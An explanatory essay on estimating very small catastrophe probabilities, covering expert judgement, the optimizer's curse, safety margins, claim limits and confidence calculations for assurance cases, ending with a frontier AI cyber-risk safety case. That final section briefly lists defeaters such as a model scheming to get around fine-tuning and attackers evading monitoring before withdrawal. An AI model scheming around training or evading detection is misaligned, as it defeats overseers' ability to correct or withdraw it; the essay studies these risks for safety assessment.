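Many inputs to a risk analysis are experts' judgements, and people find tiny probabilities hard to judge. For catastrophes, background data and feedback on how predictions turned out are both scarce. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in their review *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that invalid judgements are common where experts lack either.

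The best evidence that some people forecast well comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. We can learn little from it about forecasting rare disasters, because the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue that expert judgement fails to reflect the risk of extreme events.

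In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 89 "superforecasters", who had good records on short-range questions, and 80 experts for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and payments for persuading others.

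In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a side experiment with the public that gave a more troubling result. Several hundred people first gave median estimates of 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, drops by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

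Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so the experiment doesn't show which answers were better. Some participants seem to have used the list only to express "very unlikely". When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from it, several people picked the lowest one that was left. If an analyst puts such an answer into a risk model, the number may reflect how the question was worded. The institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview, and they may be less easily swayed. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, also found that the phrasing of questions substantially changed their forecasts.

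Reference points can help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. This is one anecdote, but researchers can use questions with known answers to test methods of asking about small probabilities without waiting for a catastrophe. Karger said early data from a few hundred people suggested that some methods were more accurate than others.

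According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, with the institute, 2023), people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Morris leaves open whether even the best forecasters can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 100 million. If they can't, a decision-maker may have to treat both estimates as 1 in 100,000, which adds a safety margin of a factor of 1,000 to the lower one.

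Ordinary scoring won't settle the question soon. A common score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as zero if the event doesn't happen. A 1% forecast then scores 0.0001 and a 1-in-a-million forecast scores practically zero, so the two look almost equally good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that many of the tournament's resolved questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. It found no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk.

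### Choosing the lowest estimate

When people choose the option with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate tends to be too low, even if the estimates are unbiased overall. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. Suppose an agency compares ten designs that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Measured in powers of ten, its estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 powers of ten too low on average, so the agency will choose a design with an estimated risk of around 1 in 350,000. The true risk is about 35 times as high. With three designs, it would be about 7 times as high.

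The agency in this example picked the design whose risk was most underestimated, though nobody was careless or dishonest. Risk can also be underestimated with only one design, if analysts keep revising their assumptions and stop once the result meets the limit.

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards what is typical of similar systems, and pulling harder when the estimate is noisier. Suppose the true risks of such systems centre on 1 in 10,000, and both the true risks and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of one power of ten. The correction then halves each estimate's distance from the centre, measured in powers of ten. A reported 1 in a million becomes 1 in 100,000, ten times higher, and a reported 1 in 100 million becomes 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. If the errors are only about a factor of two, the correction multiplies these two estimates by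 1.5 and 2.1 instead.

An unusually low estimate is more likely than a typical one to be low by mistake. This is a reason to use larger margins for smaller estimates, and it doesn't depend on any particular flaw in the analysis. It matters more when estimates are noisier, and the two Shuttle estimates of 1982 and 1983 differed by a factor of at least 29.

### Whether smaller estimates are further off

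The NASA data allow a crude check of whether the ratio rises as the known risk falls. The known risks for the rockets come from curves that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to early flights.

| System | Known risk | Risk from all causes, divided by known risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delta | 36% per launch | 1 |
| Atlas | 14% per launch | 3 |
| Molniya and Soyuz | 7% per launch | 10 |
| Shuttle | 2% per flight | 5 |
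| Reactors | 0.005% per year | 4 |

The ratio rises over the first three rows and then falls. Reactors had a known risk hundreds of times smaller than the Shuttle's but a similar ratio, which fits a constant multiple better than a fixed amount of unmodelled risk. However, these are five data points from different technologies, a flight is not comparable to a reactor-year, and all the known risks are above 1 in 100,000.

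Adding more famous accidents to the table would make it misleading. If 100 projects each have a correctly estimated 1 in 100 chance of disaster, one of them will probably have a disaster, and a historian who studies only that one may conclude that its engineers were badly overconfident. Estimates that proved too high also tend to be forgotten. Jones (2019) recounts in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* that risk analysts predicted many astronaut deaths in the Apollo programme. NASA believed them but stopped the analysis because it could have damaged the programme. No Apollo crew died in space, although three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test.

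A list of accidents would make the ratio of actual to estimated risk appear to grow as estimates shrink, even when it doesn't. Suppose several systems each run 10,000 times and each has one accident. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 looks right, while an estimate of 1 in a million looks 100 times too low. The list leaves out systems with estimates of 1 in a million that had no accident, which may be nearly all of them. Castle Bravo and the other famous errors of theory and calculation have the same defect as evidence.

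An unbiased test would follow every system with a given estimate, whether or not it failed. To learn whether estimates of 1 in a million are typically five times too low, researchers would need about a million trials, in which they could expect five accidents instead of one. By the end of 2012, the world's nuclear reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years, far short of the million needed to test an annual estimate that low.

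## How large the margin must be at each size of estimate

When the accident record is too short, anyone setting a margin for a very small estimate has to work it out from how each kind of error changes as estimates shrink.

### Three error patterns

Some errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, make an estimate wrong by the same factor whatever its size. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, multiplies 1/500 by 1/500 and gets 1/25,000 instead of 1/250,000, which overstates the risk tenfold. The same slip in the other direction would call for a margin of 10, whether the right answer was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. NASA's allowance for unmodelled risk follows the same pattern, since it is a multiple of the known risk.

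Errors accumulate when factors are multiplied. With the earlier lognormal factors (a median of 1 in 10 and σ = 1), each further factor makes the stated estimate ten times smaller and the ratio of the overall probability to that estimate about 1.6 times larger. Six factors give a stated estimate of 1 in a million, but an analyst needs eight, and a stated estimate of 1 in 100 million, to get the overall probability below 1 in a million.

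Doubt about the whole argument adds the term *xh*, which can stay the same even as the stated estimate shrinks. The table gives the ratio of the overall probability to the stated estimate under each pattern.

| Stated estimate (*y*) | Constant factor of 5 | Multiplied factors of 1 in 10 | Fixed term *xh* of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
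| 1 in a million | 5 | 17 | 11 |
| 1 in a billion | 5 | 67 | 10,000 |

The estimate falls by a factor of 100,000 from the first row to the last, while the ratio for multiplied factors grows about tenfold and the ratio for the fixed term grows about 9,000-fold. Doubt about the argument matters least of the three at an estimate of 1 in 10,000, but matters far more than the other two at 1 in a billion.

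The figure of 10,000 matches an example in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini. Engineers claim that a system has at most a 1-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure each time it is used, such as each flight of a new type of aircraft. An assessor is 99% confident in the claim and sure that, even if it is false, the chance is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The assessor's upper bound on the chance of failure is then about 1 in 100,000. If the engineers supported a claim of 1 in a trillion with the same 99% confidence, the bound would barely change.

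### The margin that a threshold requires

These ratios are not yet margins, because a margin also depends on the threshold. The overall probability meets the threshold *T* if (1 − *x*)*y* + *xh* ≤ *T*. Solving for the stated estimate gives

*y* ≤ (*T* − *xh*)/(1 − *x*)

so the smallest sufficient margin *T*/*y* is (1 − *x*)*T*/(*T* − *xh*). The next table takes a doubt of 1 in 1,000 and a risk if wrong of 1 in 100, which again makes *xh* 1 in 100,000. For the last column, the analysts also expect the overall risk under a sound argument to be five times what they calculated, because of causes they left out.

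| Threshold (*T*) | Highest allowed estimate | Required margin | Required margin with unmodelled risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 11 | 55 |
| 1 in 100,000 | none above zero | none | none |

When *x* is small, the required margin depends almost entirely on the ratio of the threshold *T* to *xh*. The margin must be 1.1 when *T* is ten times *xh*, 2 when *T* is twice *xh*, and about 100 when *T* is 1% above *xh*. A margin of 2 is enough whenever *xh* is at most half of *T*, however small *T* is.

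A required margin above 2 therefore means that the threshold lies between *xh* and twice *xh*, which is a narrow range given how poorly anyone knows *xh*. In the third row, raising the risk if wrong from 1% to 1.2% pushes *xh* above the threshold, and a margin of 11 is no longer enough. A required margin of 11 mainly shows that the threshold is about as low as the argument can support, so it would be a mistake for a decision-maker to demand that margin and consider the matter settled.

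### When no estimate is low enough

Once the threshold is down to *xh*, even an estimate a million times lower brings analysts no closer to approval. They have to reduce the doubt or the risk if wrong. In the table's example, cutting either tenfold lowers *xh* to 1 in a million, and the threshold of 1 in 100,000 then needs a margin of only 1.1.

Fallback arguments, like the layered ones about black holes, can do this, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend them. In the aircraft example, suppose the engineers add a fallback claim that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 even if their main claim is wrong. If the assessor is 90% confident in the fallback and keeps 1 in 1,000 as the worst case, the bound drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.1 in a million. Even this fairly weak fallback lowers the bound about ninefold, whereas making the main claim a thousand times stronger would barely lower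 it.

Designers can also reduce the harm if their argument is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analyst calculates that the chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved, and recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should refuse, because the calculation may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous.

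The formula can be used to answer the analyst in terms of cost per life saved. If doubt about the estimate makes the overall probability of sinking 1,000 times the stated one, the lifeboats cost about a million dollars per expected life saved instead of a billion, and many safety agencies would pay that. Similar reasoning supports Sweden's plan to seal nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. Hansson remarks that the usual standards of probabilistic analysis would not call for all these barriers. The extra barriers make sense because the copper may fail for a reason that nobody included in the calculation.

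### Claims with a stated confidence

Assessors of safety-critical software often have no basis for estimating *h*. They may be willing to state only their confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below some level. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out the worst case consistent with such a statement.

Suppose an expert believes, with probability 1 − *x*, that the probability of failure on demand is below *y*. The expert says nothing about how likely the values are on either side of *y*. The most pessimistic reading puts every value below *y* at *y* itself, and every value above it at 1, meaning certain failure. The expert's overall probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

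(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

which is the overall-probability formula with *h* set to 1.

Bloomfield and colleagues applied the bound to a habit they had seen in real safety cases. An engineer who needs to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 gathers evidence for 1 in 10,000, and treats the tenfold gap as enough to make the weaker claim certain. Under the bound, the gap is enough only if the engineer is at least 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. Even if the stronger claim were that the software is perfect, the engineer would need 99.9% confidence, because the bound assumes the worst case, in which imperfect software always fails.

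Widening the margin to 100 barely reduces the confidence needed. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, an expert would still need 99.90% confidence in a figure of 1 in 100,000. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in an even smaller figure. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

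In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that any upper bound on failure probability that an expert states with certainty must be larger than the expert's doubt about the stronger claim behind it. In their example of informal reasoning, someone who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 feels entitled to be certain that it is below 1 in 1,000. With 1% doubt, however, they can be certain only that it is below about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues considered this result too conservative for practical use when it rests on prior belief alone. It assumes that a system which misses its target fails every time, and a few successful runs would refute that.

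Under a less extreme assumption about *h*, the margin may not need to grow as the estimate shrinks. Bloomfield and colleagues mention an assessor who is sure of not being wrong by more than a factor of 100. Then *h* is at most 100*y*, and the overall probability is at most (1 + 99*x*)*y*. A margin of 2 covers a doubt of 1%, and a margin of 11 covers a doubt of 10%, whatever the size of the estimate. Doubt about an argument can therefore multiply the estimate by a constant factor if the risk if wrong falls along with the estimate, or add a fixed amount if it doesn't.

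Bloomfield and colleagues call such limits on *h* harder to defend than the worst case. These limits also get harder to defend as *y* shrinks. For a stated estimate of 1 in 1,000, a factor of 100 means the risk is at most 1 in 10 if the argument is wrong, which testers could check with a few dozen runs. For an estimate of 1 in a billion, the same factor means the risk is at most 1 in 10 million even if the argument is wrong, and few tests could establish that.

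### Discounting by a level or two

The industrial standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. A level-2 function that operates on demand has a failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a level-1 function between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Bloomfield and colleagues asked what happens when an assessor is unsure of a system's level but judges level 2 most likely.

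They assumed that the assessor's beliefs follow a lognormal distribution whose most likely value, the mode, is 0.003. The mean is higher, as it was for the multiplied factors, and the gap depends only on the spread σ:

log₁₀(mean/mode) = 0.65σ²

With σ at 1.2, the mean is nearly ten times the mode. If the assessor's confidence that the system is in level 2 or better falls below about 67%, the mean rises above 0.01, which puts it in level 1. The standard requires only 70% confidence in some hardware evidence.

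This calculation gives the same ratio at every level, because σ measures spread relative to the failure rate. A system with a most likely value of 3 in a billion and the same σ would need the same margin. The margin has to grow at stricter levels only if assessors are less sure of their estimates there, which seems likely but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Twelve experts from several European countries took part in an experiment on such judgements. They heard a 20-minute presentation about a safety function, asked for more information, saw the answers to all the requests, and then discussed their estimates. Three gave the system a very high failure rate, and the rest were more favourable. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the group had about 90% confidence that the system reached level 2, yet the resulting failure probability was 0.01, on the border with level 1. These results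 are consistent, because a 10% chance of a failure rate of 1 in 10 is enough to produce a mean of 0.01. With so few participants and only one system, the experiment mainly supports the assumption of a lopsided distribution.

Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that engineers can make a better case for a claimed level by showing that the system most likely belongs one level higher. If the case rests mostly on expert judgement and on having followed the prescribed development process, they suggested a larger discount, such as two levels. These margins are factors of about 10 and 100 in probability. Like NASA's multiples, their size depends on the kind of evidence, not on how small the estimate is.

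A discount of one level played a part in the approval of the Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has a software-based primary protection system and a simpler, hardware-based secondary one. The designers originally needed the primary system alone to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim than before. Regulators accepted the plant on that basis, and extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

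The weaker claim was possible because another system could provide more of the required protection. Nobody had stated how confident the experts were in 1 in 10,000, how far that confidence fell short, or how confident they needed to be in 1 in 1,000. If they had meant to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain, the worst-case bound would have required 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000, the claim they had just failed to agree on. A tenfold discount may well have been reasonable, but the formula cannot justify it without these confidence levels.

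### Counting the same doubt twice

One objection to any margin is that a proper probability already includes all the uncertainty. If analysts report the overall probability, decision-makers can compare it directly with the threshold, and the right margin is 1.

The required margins in the earlier table apply to the stated estimate, not to the overall probability. If the stated estimate is 1 in a million and *xh* is 1 in 100,000, the overall probability is 1.1 in 100,000, which meets a threshold of 2 in 100,000. The table lists a margin of 2 for that threshold. An official who mistakenly applied that margin to the overall probability would require it to be no more than 1 in 100,000 and would reject an acceptable system.

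However, few reports give a complete overall probability. In practice, a report should list the doubts its estimate already includes, so that the margin covers only the rest.

Some extra precautions do not count the same doubt twice. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014), a review of how engineers calculate the safety of structures, explains that the Bayesian approach should in principle handle all the uncertainties, but that engineers in practice also use robust design and quality assurance. These measures change the structure and how the work is done, as well as the numbers in the calculation. Checking the drawings lowers the chance of a mistake, and a building that can lose a column without collapsing suffers less from a mistake that goes unnoticed.

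Cautious numbers can also mislead when people reuse them for a different question. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is 1 in 100,000 per demand, and allows a 1% chance that it always fails. The overall probability of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 100. Someone who treats this as the failure rate for each of 1,000 separate demands will calculate a chance of about 1 in 23,000 that the system survives them all. The expert's beliefs actually imply a 98% chance, because a system that doesn't always fail will nearly always survive all 1,000. Bishop and colleagues warn against this shortcut and point out that the most cautious belief for one measure of reliability is generally not the most cautious for another.

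### What caution costs

Nichols and Zeckhauser raised a different complaint in *The Perils of Prudence* in 1986, when US agencies were using deliberately high estimates of cancer risk. They explained that cautious assumptions multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk.

Their examples came mostly from the Environmental Protection Agency. To estimate the greatest risk to any individual, the agency assumed a person who spends a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. To convert doses from mice to people, it scaled by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts found that choosing between two plausible options for each of three factors could change the estimate by a factor of up to 35,000.

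Uneven caution can make the public less safe. Suppose two hazards threaten equal numbers of people, and an agency has the money to deal with only one. For the first hazard, it doubles five factors in its estimate as a precaution and reports a risk of 1 in 10,000, although the expected risk is 1 in 320,000. For the second, it makes no adjustment and reports 1 in 20,000. The agency will deal with the first hazard, although the second is 16 times as dangerous.

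Some assessors reject the charge of overcaution, including the director of health standards at another US agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, who disputed it in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*. The disagreement may depend partly on whether assessors start from expected values or medians. Doubling five expected values exaggerates the expected risk 32 times. Doubling five medians that are as uncertain as the factors in the first table exaggerates it only about threefold, because the expected risk is already about ten times the product of the medians.

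Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted agencies to separate risk assessment, which is mainly science, from risk management, which involves policy. That is a good argument for setting an explicit margin between a best estimate and a threshold rather than hiding the caution in a string of assumptions, because the public can then see how much caution the decision contains and what it costs.

Caution can also prevent people from learning that a danger is imaginary. In 1969, *Nature* printed a letter warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might turn all the water on Earth into more of it and end life. By trying to repeat earlier experiments, researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson observes that they would not have tried this if they had obeyed the warning.

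Hansson proposes taking unknown dangers seriously only if acting is more uncertain than not acting. He also proposes giving them more weight when the technology is new, when its effects have no natural limits in space or time, or when it disturbs a complex system such as an ecosystem. These criteria help identify the cases where a guess about *h* should influence the decision and where a large margin is easier to justify, though they don't give a value for *h*.

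### Limits on claims and safety factors

Growing margins also give analysts a reason to report lower estimates. If a regulator raises the required margin from 10 to 100, a developer can comply without lying by adding one more safeguard to its risk model and assuming that it fails 1 time in 10. Ord and colleagues describe expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wants, as a particular danger when several imperfect models are available, and advocates of a project want the answer to be "safe". The strength of this effect is unclear, but if the larger requirement only makes estimates ten times lower, the public is no safer.

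A limit on claims removes any reward for reporting an estimate below it. The regulator sets the lowest probability that a given kind of evidence can support and treats any smaller estimate as equal to that limit. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, reports of 1 in a million and 1 in a billion count the same. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested that such a limit might accompany their discount for cases based on process and judgement.

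A claim limit works much like the fixed-term formula. The sum of two positive numbers is between one and two times the larger one, so if the regulator sets the limit equal to *xh*, the result differs from the overall probability by at most a factor of about 2. The regulator still needs a view about *xh*, but can choose one limit for a whole class of arguments instead of negotiating *x* and *h* with every applicant.

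Developers can get around a claim limit by combining systems. If two systems each meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, multiplying their failure probabilities can give 1 in 100 million, so the limit has to cover combinations too, unless there is good evidence that the systems fail independently. A limit also gives developers no credit for real improvements beyond it. A single limit for all technologies would be arbitrary, which is one reason to set limits according to the evidence. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, regards computer-based safety systems as too complex for traditional methods of reliability assessment. In its guidance, it asks for several separate lines of argument and applies additional principles about reliability claims to these systems.

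Engineers can also use safety factors without estimating a probability. Doorn and Hansson argue that safety factors are indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability, and that probabilistic analysis is usually too uncertain to provide an objective chance of failure. It is also harder to understate risk with a safety factor than with a probability, because an inspector can measure a beam.

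*Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) concluded that safety factor rules are methods for making decisions, not criteria for which decision is right. A factor of 2 may serve bridge builders well over many bridges even if it is too high for one and too low for another. But a government can't use it to work out whether its next million would save more lives if spent on a stronger bridge or a better hospital, because that comparison requires estimates of probabilities.

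## Counting doubt in an AI safety case

The doubt about an argument, *x*, often determines the lowest probability that the argument can support. Safety engineers have tried to calculate this doubt by splitting a safety case into small parts, judging each part and combining the results. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

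### Claims, evidence and assumptions

They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. An Assurance 2.0 safety case has a main claim at the top, subclaims that support it, and evidence at the bottom. Many steps also need a side-claim, an assumption that makes the step valid. For example, if engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete.

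The main claim in the cyber case is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It has two subclaims: the model would not help attackers carry out known kinds of attack, and it poses no risk of new kinds. Nobody can test a model's skill at attacks that don't exist yet, so the second subclaim depends on noticing new attacks and withdrawing the model. In the published template that Barrett and colleagues started from, this subclaim rested directly on evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticize this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), because a safety case needs an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

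Barrett and colleagues filled in part of the missing argument. They considered a claim that the company can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within another five, and the company must withdraw the model within one day of the case failing. Each of the three subclaims has its own evidence and side-claim. For the withdrawal, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. The seventh part of the argument is a side-claim that the three stages follow each other without delay.

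A reason to doubt any of these parts is called a defeater. For example, executives might ignore the emergency procedure when withdrawing the model would be expensive, and attackers try to avoid detection. Under Assurance 2.0, developers must answer each defeater, or show that the remaining risk is minor, before they put numbers on the argument. Developers usually want their system to pass, so Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to find flaws. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

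### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues put probabilities on the parts by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They replaced the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed less between rounds.

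Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's users, meaning its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely, and it gave fewer extreme probabilities. The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave seven of them a 62–73% chance of holding, including 67% for developers' incentive not to shut a system down. It gave the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, 19%. They expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of these doubts.

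When they ran the panel ten times, its estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points. The method is therefore reproducible, but agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence of accuracy, as with the five simulated experts used by Murray and colleagues. The Metaculus test also can't show whether the panel is reliable at the high confidence levels that safety cases need. On 100 questions, a forecaster who is rightly 99% sure of every answer expects one mistake, and a forecaster who is rightly 97% sure expects three, a difference that luck could easily hide.

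### Why seven parts need 99.3% each

Assurance 2.0 originally had two rules for combining the parts. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each part, which is correct if the parts are independent and the claim needs all of them. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives the lowest confidence possible under any dependence between the parts.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed values that give 48% confidence in detection, 81% in revision and 56% in withdrawal, after allowing for each stage's side-claim. Multiplying these gives about 22%, even before including the seventh part. The doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of zero.

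Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each of the seven parts would need for the seven-day claim to reach 95%. If all seven are equal, each needs about 99.3% under either rule, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. They thought this level would be extremely difficult to reach for any part, since the parts depend on how companies and attackers will behave.

Full safety cases are much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) examined six published cases, which averaged 370 elements, including 110 pieces of evidence. If a claim needs 110 independent pieces of evidence and each deserves 99.3% confidence, the confidence that all of them hold is only about 45%. Reaching 95% would take 99.95% confidence in each piece.

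Even 95% confidence is far too low for a strict risk threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and the risk if the safety case is wrong, *h*, is 1%. To keep the required margin at about 2, the total doubt can be at most 5 in 100,000. Each of the seven parts then needs about 99.9993% confidence. Nobody has shown that experts or language models can distinguish that level of confidence from 99.9%.

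### Three kinds of support

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. Under both rules, confidence falls as a case gets longer, almost regardless of the argument. Adding a second kind of evidence for the same claim would lower confidence, when it should raise it.

Their new method starts from all the ways a claim could be false and identifies which of these each subclaim rules out. The right calculation depends on how the subclaims combine.

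Diverse subclaims support the same claim by different means. Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, which could be dangerous if a fault activated it. They are 95% confident from tests and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

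Partitioned subclaims each cover a different situation. In one example, 60% of the concern is about a first hazard alone, 30% is about a second hazard alone, and 10% is about everything else, including both at once. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims, the weighted average is 90.5%. Averaging works here because only one of the three situations will apply. It would be wrong for a system that is sure to face both hazards separately during its life, because the system would have to survive both. If the first two subclaims were independent, confidence that it would do so would be 90% times 95%, or 85.5%.

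Cumulative subclaims build on each other, so the claim needs all of them. Analysts multiply together their confidence in each subclaim, given that the earlier ones are true. The seven-day claim is cumulative because staff can't respond to an attack that nobody has detected. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked it and again got about 22%. The product rule is exactly right for this argument, so their new method does not relax the 99.3% requirement.

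The next table, adapted from an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, shows how much the choice of rule matters. It combines three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. For the cumulative rule, confidence in the last two rises to 89% and 95% once the earlier subclaims are assumed true.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% | 45% |
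| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% | 39% |
| Cumulative | Multiply, assuming earlier subclaims are true | 76% | 24% |
| Partitioned, with equal weights | Average the confidences | 85% | 15% |
| Same claim, complete overlap | Take the highest confidence | 90% | 10% |
| Diverse and independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The doubt varies 150-fold, even though the three starting judgements are the same. With a risk if wrong of 1%, *xh* could range from 3 in 100,000 to 4.5 in 1,000. A developer who wants a low number therefore has a strong incentive to describe evidence as diverse, and an assessor should check that description before looking at the percentages.

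Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by multiplying the result by confidence in the side-claim, which here states that the subclaims are diverse and independent. In the example of unreachable code, 90% confidence in the side-claim reduces the total from 99.5% to about 89.5%. This seems too harsh, because the tests alone gave 95%, and the engineers would still have them if the two methods were not independent. Giving 90% weight to the 99.5% figure and 10% weight to the 95% figure yields about 99%.

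### The case against numbers

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. They often took an example from a method's inventors and changed the inputs. In one example, they lowered confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

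Averaging could also hide a weak subclaim among strong ones. If 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 10%, the average is still about 95%. The result could also depend on how the analyst divided up the argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but if the analyst splits the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these results because assessors check the logic first. They would reject an argument with a 10% subclaim, or one with an almost certainly incomplete list of hazards, before calculating anything. If they did the calculation for the hazard list anyway, multiplying by their confidence in the side-claim would cut the result to about 0.009%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the splitting example contrived, since assessors should have less confidence in each smaller part than in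 the whole. Their own method allows a better answer, which is to weight the subclaims. If the ten parts share the weight of the subclaim they replace, the average stays at 72.5%.

These replies deal with the counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway also made a more basic objection, that inventors of such methods usually present an example with a plausible answer and seldom test their methods through controlled experiments or historical studies. Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on examples, and they don't report testing whether claims held with 95% confidence turn out true 95% of the time. Such a test looks feasible with a hundred finished cases, since about one claim in 20 should fail. It would not be feasible for claims held with 99.9993% confidence, since only about seven in a million should fail.

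Many practitioners are sceptical too. According to Barrett and colleagues, only one of 19 practitioners interviewed for another study had a positive view of numerical methods, and 13 had a negative one. Applying these methods may not take long. Diemert and Weber estimated 13 to 26 hours for a case with about 350 elements, but they assumed an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence. That seems optimistic for a question such as whether a company would withdraw a profitable model.

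Bloomfield and Rushby see the numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and find weak parts, a more modest use than calculating *x* for a catastrophe. But they also give a formula for the risk when an argument might be wrong, which is the same as the formula for the overall probability. Anyone who uses it needs a value for *x*, and a rough value with a visible derivation is better than leaving *x* at zero.

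### What a second argument adds

Suppose a developer has one argument that a model can't cause a catastrophe, with a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. Then *xh* is 5 in 10,000. Lowering the stated estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion reduces the overall probability of catastrophe only from 5.01 to 5.00 in 10,000.

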